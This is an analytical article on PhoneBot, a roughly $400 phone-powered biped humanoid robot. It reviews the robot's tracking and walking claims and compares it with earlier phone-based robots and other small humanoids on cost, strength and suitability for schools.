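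All of this keeps the camera pointed at a person, but the heading policy alone can't make the robot follow them because it has no input for forward speed. The app would have to switch to the walking policy and choose a speed based on the person's distance. It could estimate that distance from their height in the picture, since a person twice as far away looks half as tall. Hou and colleagues do not describe how the app does this.

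The paper's abstract lists "vision-based human following", but its conclusion calls the hardware demonstration "camera-heading control", which fits the photographs better. A summary in Udinmwen's article says the robot "tracks people", which is also accurate. Antipov goes further, with a headline describing the phone getting up and walking after a person.

PhoneBot may well be able to follow a walking person, since it can both walk and track. But its camera shakes more when it walks, and an adult's normal pace is nearly three times the highest speed it was commanded to walk at in training. The person would have to walk slowly or keep stopping.

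The paper gives conflicting accounts of which camera detects people, so it is unclear which setup the tracking photograph shows. If the robot was using the front camera, the demonstration did not test the setup described in the paper's text, where the rear camera is used for both detection and ARCore.

The team behind OpenBot, a wheeled phone robot from 2020, measured how reliably different phones could follow a person. The cheapest phone they tried, a Nokia 2.2, detected and followed a person about half the time, according to VentureBeat's *Intel researchers design smartphone-powered robot that costs $50 to assemble*. The recent mid-range phones tracked people consistently at 10 images a second or more because they had chips designed to speed up AI calculations. So even on a wheeled robot, the choice of phone can determine whether following works reliably. A success rate for each of PhoneBot's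 four phones would be more useful to a builder than the share of the processor that detection used.

### Filming, telepresence and conversation

Hou and colleagues also list filming and mobile telepresence among PhoneBot's capabilities. In telepresence, a person elsewhere steers the robot and sees through its camera. The paper reports no test of either use, and its description of the app does not explain how they work.

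Filming and telepresence are both plausible, since any smartphone can record video and make video calls. Filming should work best when the robot stands still and turns to follow its subject, because walking would shake the picture. Telepresence is harder because the remote user's commands must travel over the internet and the user sees the room with a delay. The robot could walk into a table leg before the user saw it, though a late steering command would not directly upset its balance, because the walking policy still runs on the phone.

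The paper describes the conversation system in more detail, including the laptop's part in it, but does not report how long a person waits for an answer or how often the software misrecognizes speech. Noise from thirteen servos close to the microphone could make speech recognition less accurate while the robot moves.

### What fuller testing looks like

Other groups have reported more about how their physical robots performed. Su and colleagues reported that their four-legged robot succeeded in nine of ten attempts to turn on its hind legs. Shi and colleagues found that ToddlerBot fell more often as it kept walking and its motors warmed up. Results like these would help a school judge whether a robot will last through a lesson.

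Someone with a PhoneBot could make similar measurements in an afternoon. To test walking, they could mark out 3 metres of floor and have the robot walk it ten times at each of three commanded speeds, recording the time and any falls. If the robot actually moved at 0.5 metres per second, each walk would take six seconds. To test standing up, they could lay the robot face down twenty times and count the successes, then repeat the test with the battery nearly empty. One long walk on a full charge would give the running time and show whether the servos overheat.

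### The limits the team states, and its plans

Hou and colleagues name three limits: the robot has no arms, it learned to walk only on flat ground, and its servos are too weak for heavy loads or very dynamic movement. They plan to work on walking over uneven ground, lightweight arms, and a language model that can direct the robot.

Uneven ground will probably require new training. The current walking reward encourages the robot to lift each foot 3 cm and keep its soles level. A carpet edge might cause no trouble, but a higher door sill could catch a toe. A wheelchair ramp typically slopes by about 5 degrees, and a foot held level on it would land on one edge. The robot has no sensors in its feet, so it would have to infer the slope from its joint angles and the tilt of its body.

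The paper gives no maximum payload, but arms would take up part of the load the legs can carry. Three more XL430 servos per arm would add 343 grams, or 19% of the robot's weight, before counting any frame, and would cost $143 at the paper's price. When the robot stands on one bent leg, as in the earlier example, the extra weight would raise the knee torque from about 0.9 to 1.05 N·m. Smaller servos would make more sense, since an arm that lifts light objects needs much less torque than a leg. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that arms and rough ground will change the forces on the robot and the demands on its motors, so the training will have to account for both.

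The language model currently only generates replies in conversation. The team wants it to turn spoken instructions and camera images into commands for skills the robot has already learned. If someone said "come over here", for example, the model might send the heading policy a command to face the speaker and then send the walking policy a forward speed. The trained policies would still control balance, so the model could take a second or two to produce a command without making the robot fall.

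Running that model on the phone would remove the need for a laptop, but the three prepaid phones have only 4 GB of memory each, which Android and the PhoneBot app also have to use. A language model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 GB even at four bits per parameter, so these phones would need a much smaller one. The language model would also have to share the processor with the walking policy without delaying the next set of joint angles.

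## Earlier robots that used a phone as their computer

Hobbyists, companies and universities had been putting phones on robots for well over a decade when PhoneBot appeared. Most of these robots ran on wheels or tracks, but a few had legs.

### Toys and trucks

Cellbots, a group of hobbyists, was writing open-source Android software for robots by about 2010. Oros and Krichmar (2013) report in *Smartphone Based Robotics* that a phone with this software could control robot bodies people already owned, such as Lego Mindstorms kits. They put the cost at $30 to $300.

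Romo was an iPhone toy made by Romotive, a company founded in 2011. The phone docked in a $150 base with tracks, and the robot could follow a face or be used for telepresence. Alfred Lin, an investor in the company, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *Zipline ft Keller Cliffton* that buyers loved Romo at first but stopped using it within two weeks, some within a day. In 2014 the founder, Keller Cliffton, gave up on toys and turned the company into Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone.

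Oros and Krichmar built robots from radio-controlled trucks at the University of California, Irvine. The body cost about $350, and an interface board connected the phone to the motors by USB cable or Bluetooth. In one experiment, the phone ran a network of 60 simulated neurons that learned which of two places in a field held a reward. When the researchers moved the reward, the robot kept returning to the old place for about two minutes before exploring again. The network updated ten times a second, a fifth of PhoneBot's rate, which is enough for a truck because it stays upright between updates.

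They also timed their app's main loop. Hou and colleagues don't report a similar measurement for PhoneBot. On a Samsung Galaxy S III with the camera, sensors and motor board running, the loop took an average of 9.6 milliseconds over five minutes, with a standard deviation of 5.7 milliseconds. Variation of that size would usually fit within PhoneBot's 20-millisecond cycle, but a standard deviation doesn't show the longest delay.

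### OpenBot

*OpenBot* (Müller and Koltun, 2020), from Intel's research laboratory, describes a four-wheeled robot body whose parts cost about $50, or $30 per body for someone building five. The paper criticises earlier phone robots, including the Irvine robot, for sending data to a computer for processing. This is only partly fair, because the Irvine robot streamed data to a computer but ran its neural network on the phone.

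In both OpenBot and PhoneBot, the phone handles the camera and the neural networks, and a small board in the body passes the phone's commands to the motors. OpenBot's four motors cost $14 in total, including tyres, while PhoneBot's thirteen servos cost $310.70. Most of the price difference between the two bodies comes from the motors that legs require.

Müller and Koltun tested whether OpenBot could follow a person from an office to a coffee machine and back, a route with eight turns. They tried ten phones, each with an older and a newer version of the software that detects people. Four of the phones show the pattern:

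| Phone | Price | Older detector: images per second | Older detector: success | Newer detector: images per second | Newer detector: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei P30 Pro | $650 | 33 | 100% | 30 | 100% |
| Xiaomi Note 8 | $170 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 100% |
| Samsung Note 8 | $300 | 6 | 33% | 10 | 100% |
| Nokia 2.2 | $120 | 4 | 0% | 5 | 0% |

Across all ten phones, following worked at least 83% of the time when the phone processed 8 or more images a second, and mostly failed at 6 or fewer. The Samsung result is the most useful because the software got faster while the phone and the robot stayed the same. The newer detector may also have been more accurate, but it made little difference on phones that were already fast enough.

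Faster ordinary processors are a more likely reason for the newer phones' success than chips designed for AI. Müller and Koltun credit the AI chips, and VentureBeat repeated their explanation, but the two researchers' test ran the detector on a single thread of each phone's main processor, so the AI chips can't have helped.

In a second experiment, a person drove the robot around office corridors for about 30 minutes with a Xiaomi Mi 9 phone, and a neural network learned to imitate the driver. The robot then tried to drive short stretches of corridor by itself, 18 times with each phone. It succeeded in 89% of attempts with the Mi 9 and in 67% to 94% with eight phones that had not been used in training. Each attempt counts for nearly six percentage points, so small differences between phones mean little, but the slowest phone had the lowest score.

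The network also succeeded in 78% to 89% of attempts on three more copies of the body. The cheap motors made most bodies pull to one side. Training the network on data from three bodies instead of one helped it correct for this, and the robot stopped hitting things when the team tested the network on a fourth body. PhoneBot's training varies the simulated motors for the same purpose, but Hou and colleagues do not report testing it on several physical robots.

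### Task success and processor load

A builder can use OpenBot's results to see whether a phone can do a particular job, and PhoneBot's processor measurements to help judge whether the phone has enough processing power left to run something else at the same time.

Low processor use can hide a slow detector, though. A detector that runs on one core of an eight-core phone can never use more than an eighth of the processor, even if it is too slow to keep a person in view.

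A success rate, by contrast, combines the effects of the phone, camera, software and building. It doesn't show why a robot failed or how close it came to failing, so a builder needs both kinds of measurement.

*OpenBot* (2020) was last revised in March 2021, and the phones in it went on sale between 2017 and 2019, so its ranking of phones is now mainly of historical interest. Müller and Koltun expected cheap phones to become fast enough soon. PhoneBot's $50 phones are about five years newer than the Nokia and are probably fast enough.

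### What legs add

A late command has a much smaller effect on OpenBot than on PhoneBot. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, OpenBot would roll about 19 cm during a 127-millisecond gap, the longest that Mahmood and colleagues recorded over Wi-Fi. It might miss a turn or bump into a chair. If PhoneBot were leaning, its lean could more than double in that time without correction.

The phone's motion sensor (IMU) also matters more in PhoneBot than in OpenBot, because PhoneBot uses it to balance. OpenBot's app recorded the IMU readings, but both of its neural networks used only the camera image, so a phone with a poor gyroscope could drive the robot as well as one with a good gyroscope. If PhoneBot's phone sits 3 degrees crooked in its mount, an upright robot appears to be leaning. Correcting this false lean would move a weight 25 cm above the floor about 1.3 cm to one side.

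### Phones on two legs before PhoneBot

*Smartphone-controlled humanoid robot* (Claire, 2013) describes a two-legged robot that predates PhoneBot, made by the Swiss company Seeberger Robotics & Design. It used an Android phone connected by USB to a controller for 24 servos. A person steered it with a gamepad, voice commands or sensor gloves. Claire does not say whether the robot carried the phone or how well it walked.

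MobBob, a hobby project from 2015, was a walking robot that carried its phone. Its 3D-printed body cost about $30, including four small servos, according to the project page, *MobBob*. The phone recognised speech, detected faces and followed a coloured ball. It sent commands such as "walk 3 steps forward" over Bluetooth to a microcontroller, which played back a prepared sequence of servo positions.

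This arrangement made wireless faults less dangerous. Another builder told Chan (2015), MobBob's designer, that the robot sometimes stopped accepting commands. Chan suspected that the phone was waiting for a lost Bluetooth message, and made the app stop waiting after ten seconds. MobBob could stand still for that long, but PhoneBot could fall if it lost contact for a fraction of a second while walking. In return, PhoneBot can adjust each step as it starts to tip, which a prepared sequence can't do.

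RoBoHoN was itself an Android phone. Sharp launched it in Japan at 198,000 yen before tax, roughly $1,800 at the time (Sharp, 2016). It stood 19.5 cm tall, weighed 390 grams and had 13 servos, the same number as PhoneBot. It could walk, make calls and project pictures onto a wall. In 2017, Sharp released a cheaper version without the cellular function (Catwell, 2017).

PhoneBot shares some of the engineering problems Sharp faced with RoBoHoN. Sharp says some of its robots fell over in walking tests because small errors in their parts added up. The engineers solved this by setting every part to a known zero position before assembly. PhoneBot's policy is instead trained to tolerate servos mounted up to 3 degrees off. RoBoHoN also moved more slowly when its battery was low. The same precaution could help PhoneBot, whose servos weaken as the battery drains.

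Of the earlier robots, Mr. Rashid, a 166 cm humanoid that couldn't walk, had the electronics most like PhoneBot's. Jibawi, Said and colleagues built it for the lobby of a housing office in Dubai and described it in *Smartphone-based Home Robotics* (2018). An iPad ran the conversation and an iPhone tracked faces. Both sent commands over Wi-Fi to a router connected to a Raspberry Pi, which controlled 13 DYNAMIXEL servos in the arms, neck and torso. The hardware cost about $6,800, a third of the price of Pepper, a commercial humanoid.

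Mr. Rashid needed two devices because the iPad was too slow to hold a conversation while also listening for the robot's wake phrase. Responses took more than 300 milliseconds on one device and 105 with a separate iPhone. Adding a device was enough because the delay only made the robot seem sluggish. The robot's motors played ten recorded gestures and turned its head, and a wooden base kept it upright.

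The Seeberger robot and RoBoHoN cast doubt on Jibawi and colleagues' claim that nobody had previously tried to run a humanoid entirely on mobile devices.

### What is new about PhoneBot

Hou and colleagues write that they apply OpenBot's idea to a biped, and they do not claim to have built the first phone-powered humanoid. Their paper does not mention the Seeberger robot, MobBob, RoBoHoN or Mr. Rashid, so a reader could easily overestimate how new the idea is.

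PhoneBot walks using a policy trained in simulation. The policy runs on an ordinary phone that the owner can remove and replace, and it uses the phone's motion sensor to recalculate every joint angle fifty times a second. None of the earlier robots is known to have combined these features. MobBob walked without sensing its balance, and Sharp does not say how RoBoHoN used its gyroscope.

The parts that PhoneBot combines had been developed separately. ToddlerBot, a small humanoid with cheap servos, had already learned to walk in simulation. Jibawi and colleagues also cite a 2015 paper on drones powered by smartphones. Drones, like walking robots, need constant correction. PhoneBot's achievement is to make these parts work together on a walking robot with a $400 body.

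### Why earlier projects faded

Romo depended on Apple's connectors. Some bases had the old 30-pin plug and others had its replacement, Lightning. Apple has since moved the iPhone to USB-C. PhoneBot avoids this problem because the phone connects to the body over Wi-Fi.

But wireless links have compatibility problems too. Chan's app could find MobBob's Bluetooth board when running on Google's Nexus phones but not on a Samsung S6, so Chan had to rewrite the search. PhoneBot uses simpler Wi-Fi messages, which worked on phones from three brands.

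Giving up the cable also has disadvantages. Oros and Krichmar put the one-way delay at about 1 to 4 milliseconds over USB, compared with tens of milliseconds over Bluetooth. A newer version of their interface board could also charge the phone through the cable, whereas PhoneBot's phone has to run on its own battery.

Even with a Wi-Fi connection, a phone has to fit the robot physically. Romo's dock is too small for an iPhone X, and MobBob's printed holder fits only a few models unless the builder redesigns it. PhoneBot's mount has to hold each new phone firmly enough for the phone's motion sensor to track the motion of the robot's body.

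Software updates caused more trouble for Romo. A customer reviewing Navideck Labs' *Romo*, a revived version of the app, says the original stopped working after its maker abandoned it and Apple updated its operating system. The revived app lists support only up to iOS 17, from 2023. PhoneBot's app could fail in the same way, because it relies on Android and several Google software packages that will keep changing. A school could postpone the problem by setting aside a few phones for the robots and not updating their software. Some Romo owners do much the same with an old iPhone 4s or 5s.

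Romo's buyers got bored with it quickly. Wi-Fi doesn't solve that problem, and PhoneBot could also go unused once students have watched it walk. Students are more likely to keep using it if a course gives them something to build with it. At Irvine, students in an Android programming course programmed one of the phone-controlled trucks to follow a green ball while avoiding obstacles.

University projects also stop being maintained when the people who built them move on. Müller and Koltun reported that, by 2020, the Irvine robot's software had not been updated in seven years. Wheelphone, a $250 phone robot from 2013, had also been neglected for years. Three of PhoneBot's four creators are students, who will eventually leave the laboratory. Romo became usable again because Romotive had published its code, which let outsiders repair the app after the company stopped supporting it. PhoneBot's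 owners would need the same access to its app and training code.

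## How PhoneBot compares with other small humanoids

Hou and colleagues compare PhoneBot with five other small humanoids. It is the lightest of the six and by far the cheapest. The table gives their figures, plus the price per joint.

| Robot | Height | Weight | Joints | Perception | Openness | Price | Price per joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOTIS OP3 | 0.51 m | 3.5 kg | 20 | Yes | Design and code | $13,800 | $690 |
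| BRUCE | 0.70 m | 4.8 kg | 16 | No | Code only | $9,000 | $563 |
| ToddlerBot | 0.56 m | 3.4 kg | 30 | Yes | Design and code | $6,000 | $200 |
| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | 0.80 m | 16.0 kg | 22 | No | Design and code | $5,000 | $227 |
| HighTorque Mini Pi | 0.52 m | 7.0 kg | 12 | No | Code only | $3,500 | $292 |
| PhoneBot | 0.48 m | 1.8 kg | 13 | Yes | Design and code | About $400, without the phone | $31 |

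ROBOTIS, which makes PhoneBot's servos, also makes the OP3, a finished robot with arms, a movable head, a camera and an Intel computer. BRUCE, an older design from PhoneBot's own laboratory, RoMeLa, is built for fast, forceful movement. Its knee motors are liquid-cooled, according to Robotic Gizmos. The PhoneBot team borrowed its motor model from ToddlerBot, a 3D-printed robot from Stanford.

Berkeley Humanoid Lite is much heavier than the others. It has arms and grippers, and its motors use 3D-printed gearboxes (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025, *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite*). The Mini Pi, from the Chinese company High Torque Robotics, is closest to PhoneBot in shape, with six motors in each leg and no arms.

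The paper does not define "perception", and the Mini Pi's "no" is debatable. HighTorque Robotics (2024) lists SLAM and navigation among its functions.

### Finished robots and boxes of parts

The OP3, BRUCE and the Mini Pi are commercial products, so their prices include assembly and the seller's profit. The figures for ToddlerBot, Berkeley Humanoid Lite and PhoneBot cover only the parts, which the buyer has to assemble. RobotLAB, an American reseller, ships the OP3 assembled, with spare batteries, a charger, tools and a hard case (*DARWIN OP3 Robot*).

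The other robots' prices also include a computer, while PhoneBot's excludes the phone. A $50 prepaid phone brings the total to $450, which hardly changes PhoneBot's position in the table. But someone who reads only Udinmwen's headline, which includes the phrase "$400 humanoid robot", would not know that the phone is extra.

Several of the rivals' prices are uncertain:

- **OP3:** RobotLAB charges $11,000, the same figure that Shi and colleagues give. In Britain, RoboSavvy's *Robotis OP3* page lists it at £8,822.56 before tax. The paper's $13,800 is exactly $12,000 plus 15%, so it may include the American import tax that seems to be missing from the paper's price for PhoneBot's servos.
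- **BRUCE:** Shi and colleagues put it at $6,500. An early offer of ten units cost $14,890 each, according to TechEBlog's *BRUCE Bipedal Robot Humanoid*.
- **Mini Pi:** CNX Software's *High Torque Robotics Mini π is a bipedal robot* lists three versions at $7,600 to $11,950, at least twice the paper's $3,500. The price may have fallen since, but a buyer should ask for a quote.
- **Berkeley Humanoid Lite:** the $5,000 is an upper limit. Chi and colleagues' itemised parts come to $4,312 in the United States and $3,236 in China.

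None of these differences would make a rival as cheap as PhoneBot, but they do affect how large its advantage looks.

### "Up to 35 times cheaper"

Some press reports call PhoneBot up to 35 times cheaper than comparable robots. The figure comes from dividing the OP3's $13,800 price by PhoneBot's $400, which gives 34.5. The OP3, the most expensive robot in the table, comes assembled with its computer, while the $400 covers only PhoneBot's parts, without the phone that serves as its main computer.

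With RobotLAB's price for the OP3 and a $50 phone included in PhoneBot's cost, the ratio falls to 24. ToddlerBot's parts cost about 13 times as much as PhoneBot's parts and phone. The Mini Pi, which also has only legs, costs about 8 times as much at the price given in the paper. The last two figures would be more useful to a school choosing between walking robots, since most of the extra money for an OP3 would go toward arms, stronger motors and labor.

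Antipov writes that the cheapest ready-made equivalents start at $3,500. That is the lowest price of any rival in the paper's table, which covers five robots and leaves out several cheaper ones.

### How much the phone saves

Judging by the parts lists of other small humanoids, using a phone as the computer and sensors explains only a small part of PhoneBot's lower cost.

Chi and colleagues price the small PC in Berkeley Humanoid Lite at $129 and its motion sensor at $13. Replacing both with a phone would save $142 out of $4,312, or about 3%, excluding the price of the phone. The robot's 22 actuators, each a motor with its gearbox and electronics, cost $3,512, and two of the larger ones together cost more than all thirteen of PhoneBot's servos.

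The computer and sensors listed for OpenLCH's *Open Low Cost Humanoid* cost $30 in total, less than the cheapest phone in the PhoneBot tests. The unfinished project, which began at a 24-hour hackathon in August 2024, lists a $10 computer, a $4 camera and a $16 motion-sensor board. A $10 computer would probably struggle to recognise people and build a map while the robot walks, but a phone may well manage it.

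The phone gives PhoneBot a lot of ability for little money, but the body is cheap mainly because it uses small, inexpensive motors and has no arms.

### What price per joint hides

PhoneBot costs $31 per joint, compared with $200 for ToddlerBot and $690 for the OP3. Cost per joint is an imperfect measure of value because it counts every joint equally and spreads the cost of the computer, battery and frame across all of them. A designer could lower the figure by adding weak, cheap motors that do nothing useful.

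Price per joint is a poor measure of a robot's usefulness for research. ROBOTIS's Darwin Mini, a toy-sized humanoid 27 cm tall, has 16 small servos and costs $499 at RobotLAB, which is also $31 per joint. But it has no camera or onboard PC, so it is much less suitable for research than an OP3.

Chi and colleagues use a measure that takes strength into account, which they adapted from Shi and colleagues:

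performance factor = average peak joint torque / (height × weight)

Torque is in newton-metres, height in metres and weight in newtons. A taller or heavier robot needs stronger joints to make the same movement, so dividing torque by height and weight makes robots of different sizes easier to compare.

PhoneBot's servos have a rated stall torque of 1.4 N·m. Dividing that by the robot's height times its weight gives 1.4 / (0.48 × 17.7), or about 0.16. ROBOTIS rates the OP3's metal-geared XM430 servos at 3.8 N·m at the same voltage, which gives 3.8 / (0.51 × 34.3), or about 0.22. Each OP3 servo is nearly three times as strong, but the OP3 is almost twice as heavy. Relative to its size, PhoneBot has about three quarters of the OP3's strength, which is impressive for servos this cheap.

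Chi and colleagues then divide the factor by price to get performance per dollar. At the paper's prices, PhoneBot scores about 26 times higher than the OP3. This comparison is fairer than price per joint, but it still counts only torque. It leaves out the OP3's arms and its metal gears, which should survive more falls than plastic ones. It also relies on rated stall torque, which a walking robot can't use in full.

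### Cheap robots missing from the table

The recent robot closest to PhoneBot in purpose is LeRobot Humanoid, which Hugging Face introduced in May 2026 (*LeRobot Humanoid*, 2026), less than five months before the PhoneBot paper. So far it consists of two legs. Its parts cost about $2,500, more than five times as much as PhoneBot with a phone. The release includes a parts list, printable files, wiring instructions and training software. Hugging Face calls the platform experimental and shows it standing under a policy trained in simulation, with more advanced behaviour still to come.

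OpenLCH appears cheaper than PhoneBot. Its listed parts cost about $320 for a 50 cm robot with 16 joints, including arms. That total leaves out the 3D-printed frame and the microphone, and the team had not settled on the computer or the battery. When the project page was last updated in autumn 2024, the robot's policy had been trained only in simulation, so the page offers no evidence that the robot can walk.

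PhoneBot's servos are not the cheapest that a small biped could use. OpenLCH uses a $13.89 servo with a nominal torque of 30 kg·cm, or about 2.9 N·m, twice the rating of PhoneBot's. Thirteen of them would cost $181 instead of $311, but using them in PhoneBot would require redesigning the brackets and retraining the policies with a new motor model.

Open Duck Mini, a hobby biped about 42 cm tall, is probably the strongest challenge to PhoneBot. It imitates a Disney robot character and walks using a policy trained in simulation. PhoneBot's motor model descends from the one used for that Disney robot. Open Duck Mini's designers advertise a parts cost of under $400, including the computer.

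Ready-made bipeds also cost much less than $3,500:

- The Darwin Mini costs $499, but RobotLAB warns that ROBOTIS has discontinued it, so spare parts may be hard to find.
- Pibo, a small robot based on the Raspberry Pi, comes assembled with a camera and motion sensors. Zwetsloot, in *Pibo the bipedal robot review*, gives its price as £851 or $1,114 and describes a version for education.
- Bumi, from the Beijing company Noetix, is about 90 cm tall. Engadget's *Chinese startup shows off a dancing humanoid robot that starts at $1,400* reports early demonstrations of it walking and dancing, with programming tools still to come. The same report puts Unitree's R1 at $5,900.

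Noetix keeps its price low differently, by designing its own control boards and motor drivers instead of paying a supplier's markup, according to VnExpress' *How China’s Noetix builds a humanoid robot cheaper than an iPhone*. It also cut its robot's weight to 12 kg, which let it use smaller motors and batteries. PhoneBot benefits from low weight in the same way, but its builders pay retail prices for servos.

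At $400, PhoneBot is unusually cheap compared with the research platforms in the paper's table, but its price is good but not remarkable for a hobby or educational biped. Its more distinctive feature is the amount of vision and computing its owner gets by adding a $50 phone.

### Which robot for which job

ToddlerBot has the best evidence for research on handling objects. Shi and colleagues trained it to move soft toys into a wagon and tested each skill 20 times. It succeeded in 90% of attempts using both hands at a table and in 75% when it had to kneel and pick a toy up from the floor. Berkeley Humanoid Lite is another option. R&D World describes videos of it writing its initials, moving blocks and handling a Rubik's Cube, and Chi and colleagues explain that a person can steer its arms remotely for such tasks. PhoneBot has no arms yet, so it can't do this work.

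The Mini Pi is the first robot to consider for carrying equipment. Its maker, HighTorque, says it can carry 5 kg, nearly three times PhoneBot's weight, and reach 1.5 metres per second, but doesn't describe how it measured these figures. ToddlerBot's limit is lower but better documented. Shi and colleagues had it hold a cup and added screws until it fell over. It carried up to 1,484 grams, about two fifths of its weight.

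A robot used only for vision and conversation may not need legs. Hugging Face's Reachy Mini (2025) is an open desktop robot for human interaction and AI programming, priced from $399 before tax and delivery. It can't fall over, which is an advantage on a desk. PhoneBot makes more sense for students who also want to study walking.

PhoneBot is best suited to teaching walking and control. It has every joint that a full walking leg needs, its training method is current, and a broken servo costs about $24 to replace. The main risk for a school is being the first outside group to build one. ToddlerBot costs far more, but a computer science student with no hardware experience built a second one in three days, including the printing. The OP3 requires no building, and RobotLAB points to the product line's long record in robot soccer.

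None of this is evidence from a classroom. RobotLAB, which sells robots, recommends about one humanoid for every five students. RobotShop's *ROBOTIS MINI Humanoid Robot Kit* page lists the Darwin Mini for grades 7 to 12 with more than 20 hours of teaching material, but gives no results from classes that used it. Hou and colleagues describe PhoneBot as a platform for education but report no lessons taught with it.

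A school might still take the risk because PhoneBot is much cheaper. Under RobotLAB's rule, a class of thirty needs six robots. Six OP3s would cost $66,000, and the parts for six ToddlerBots would cost $36,000. Six PhoneBots with phones would cost about $2,700. A teacher could also buy the parts for a seventh as spares and still spend less than the price of one ToddlerBot.
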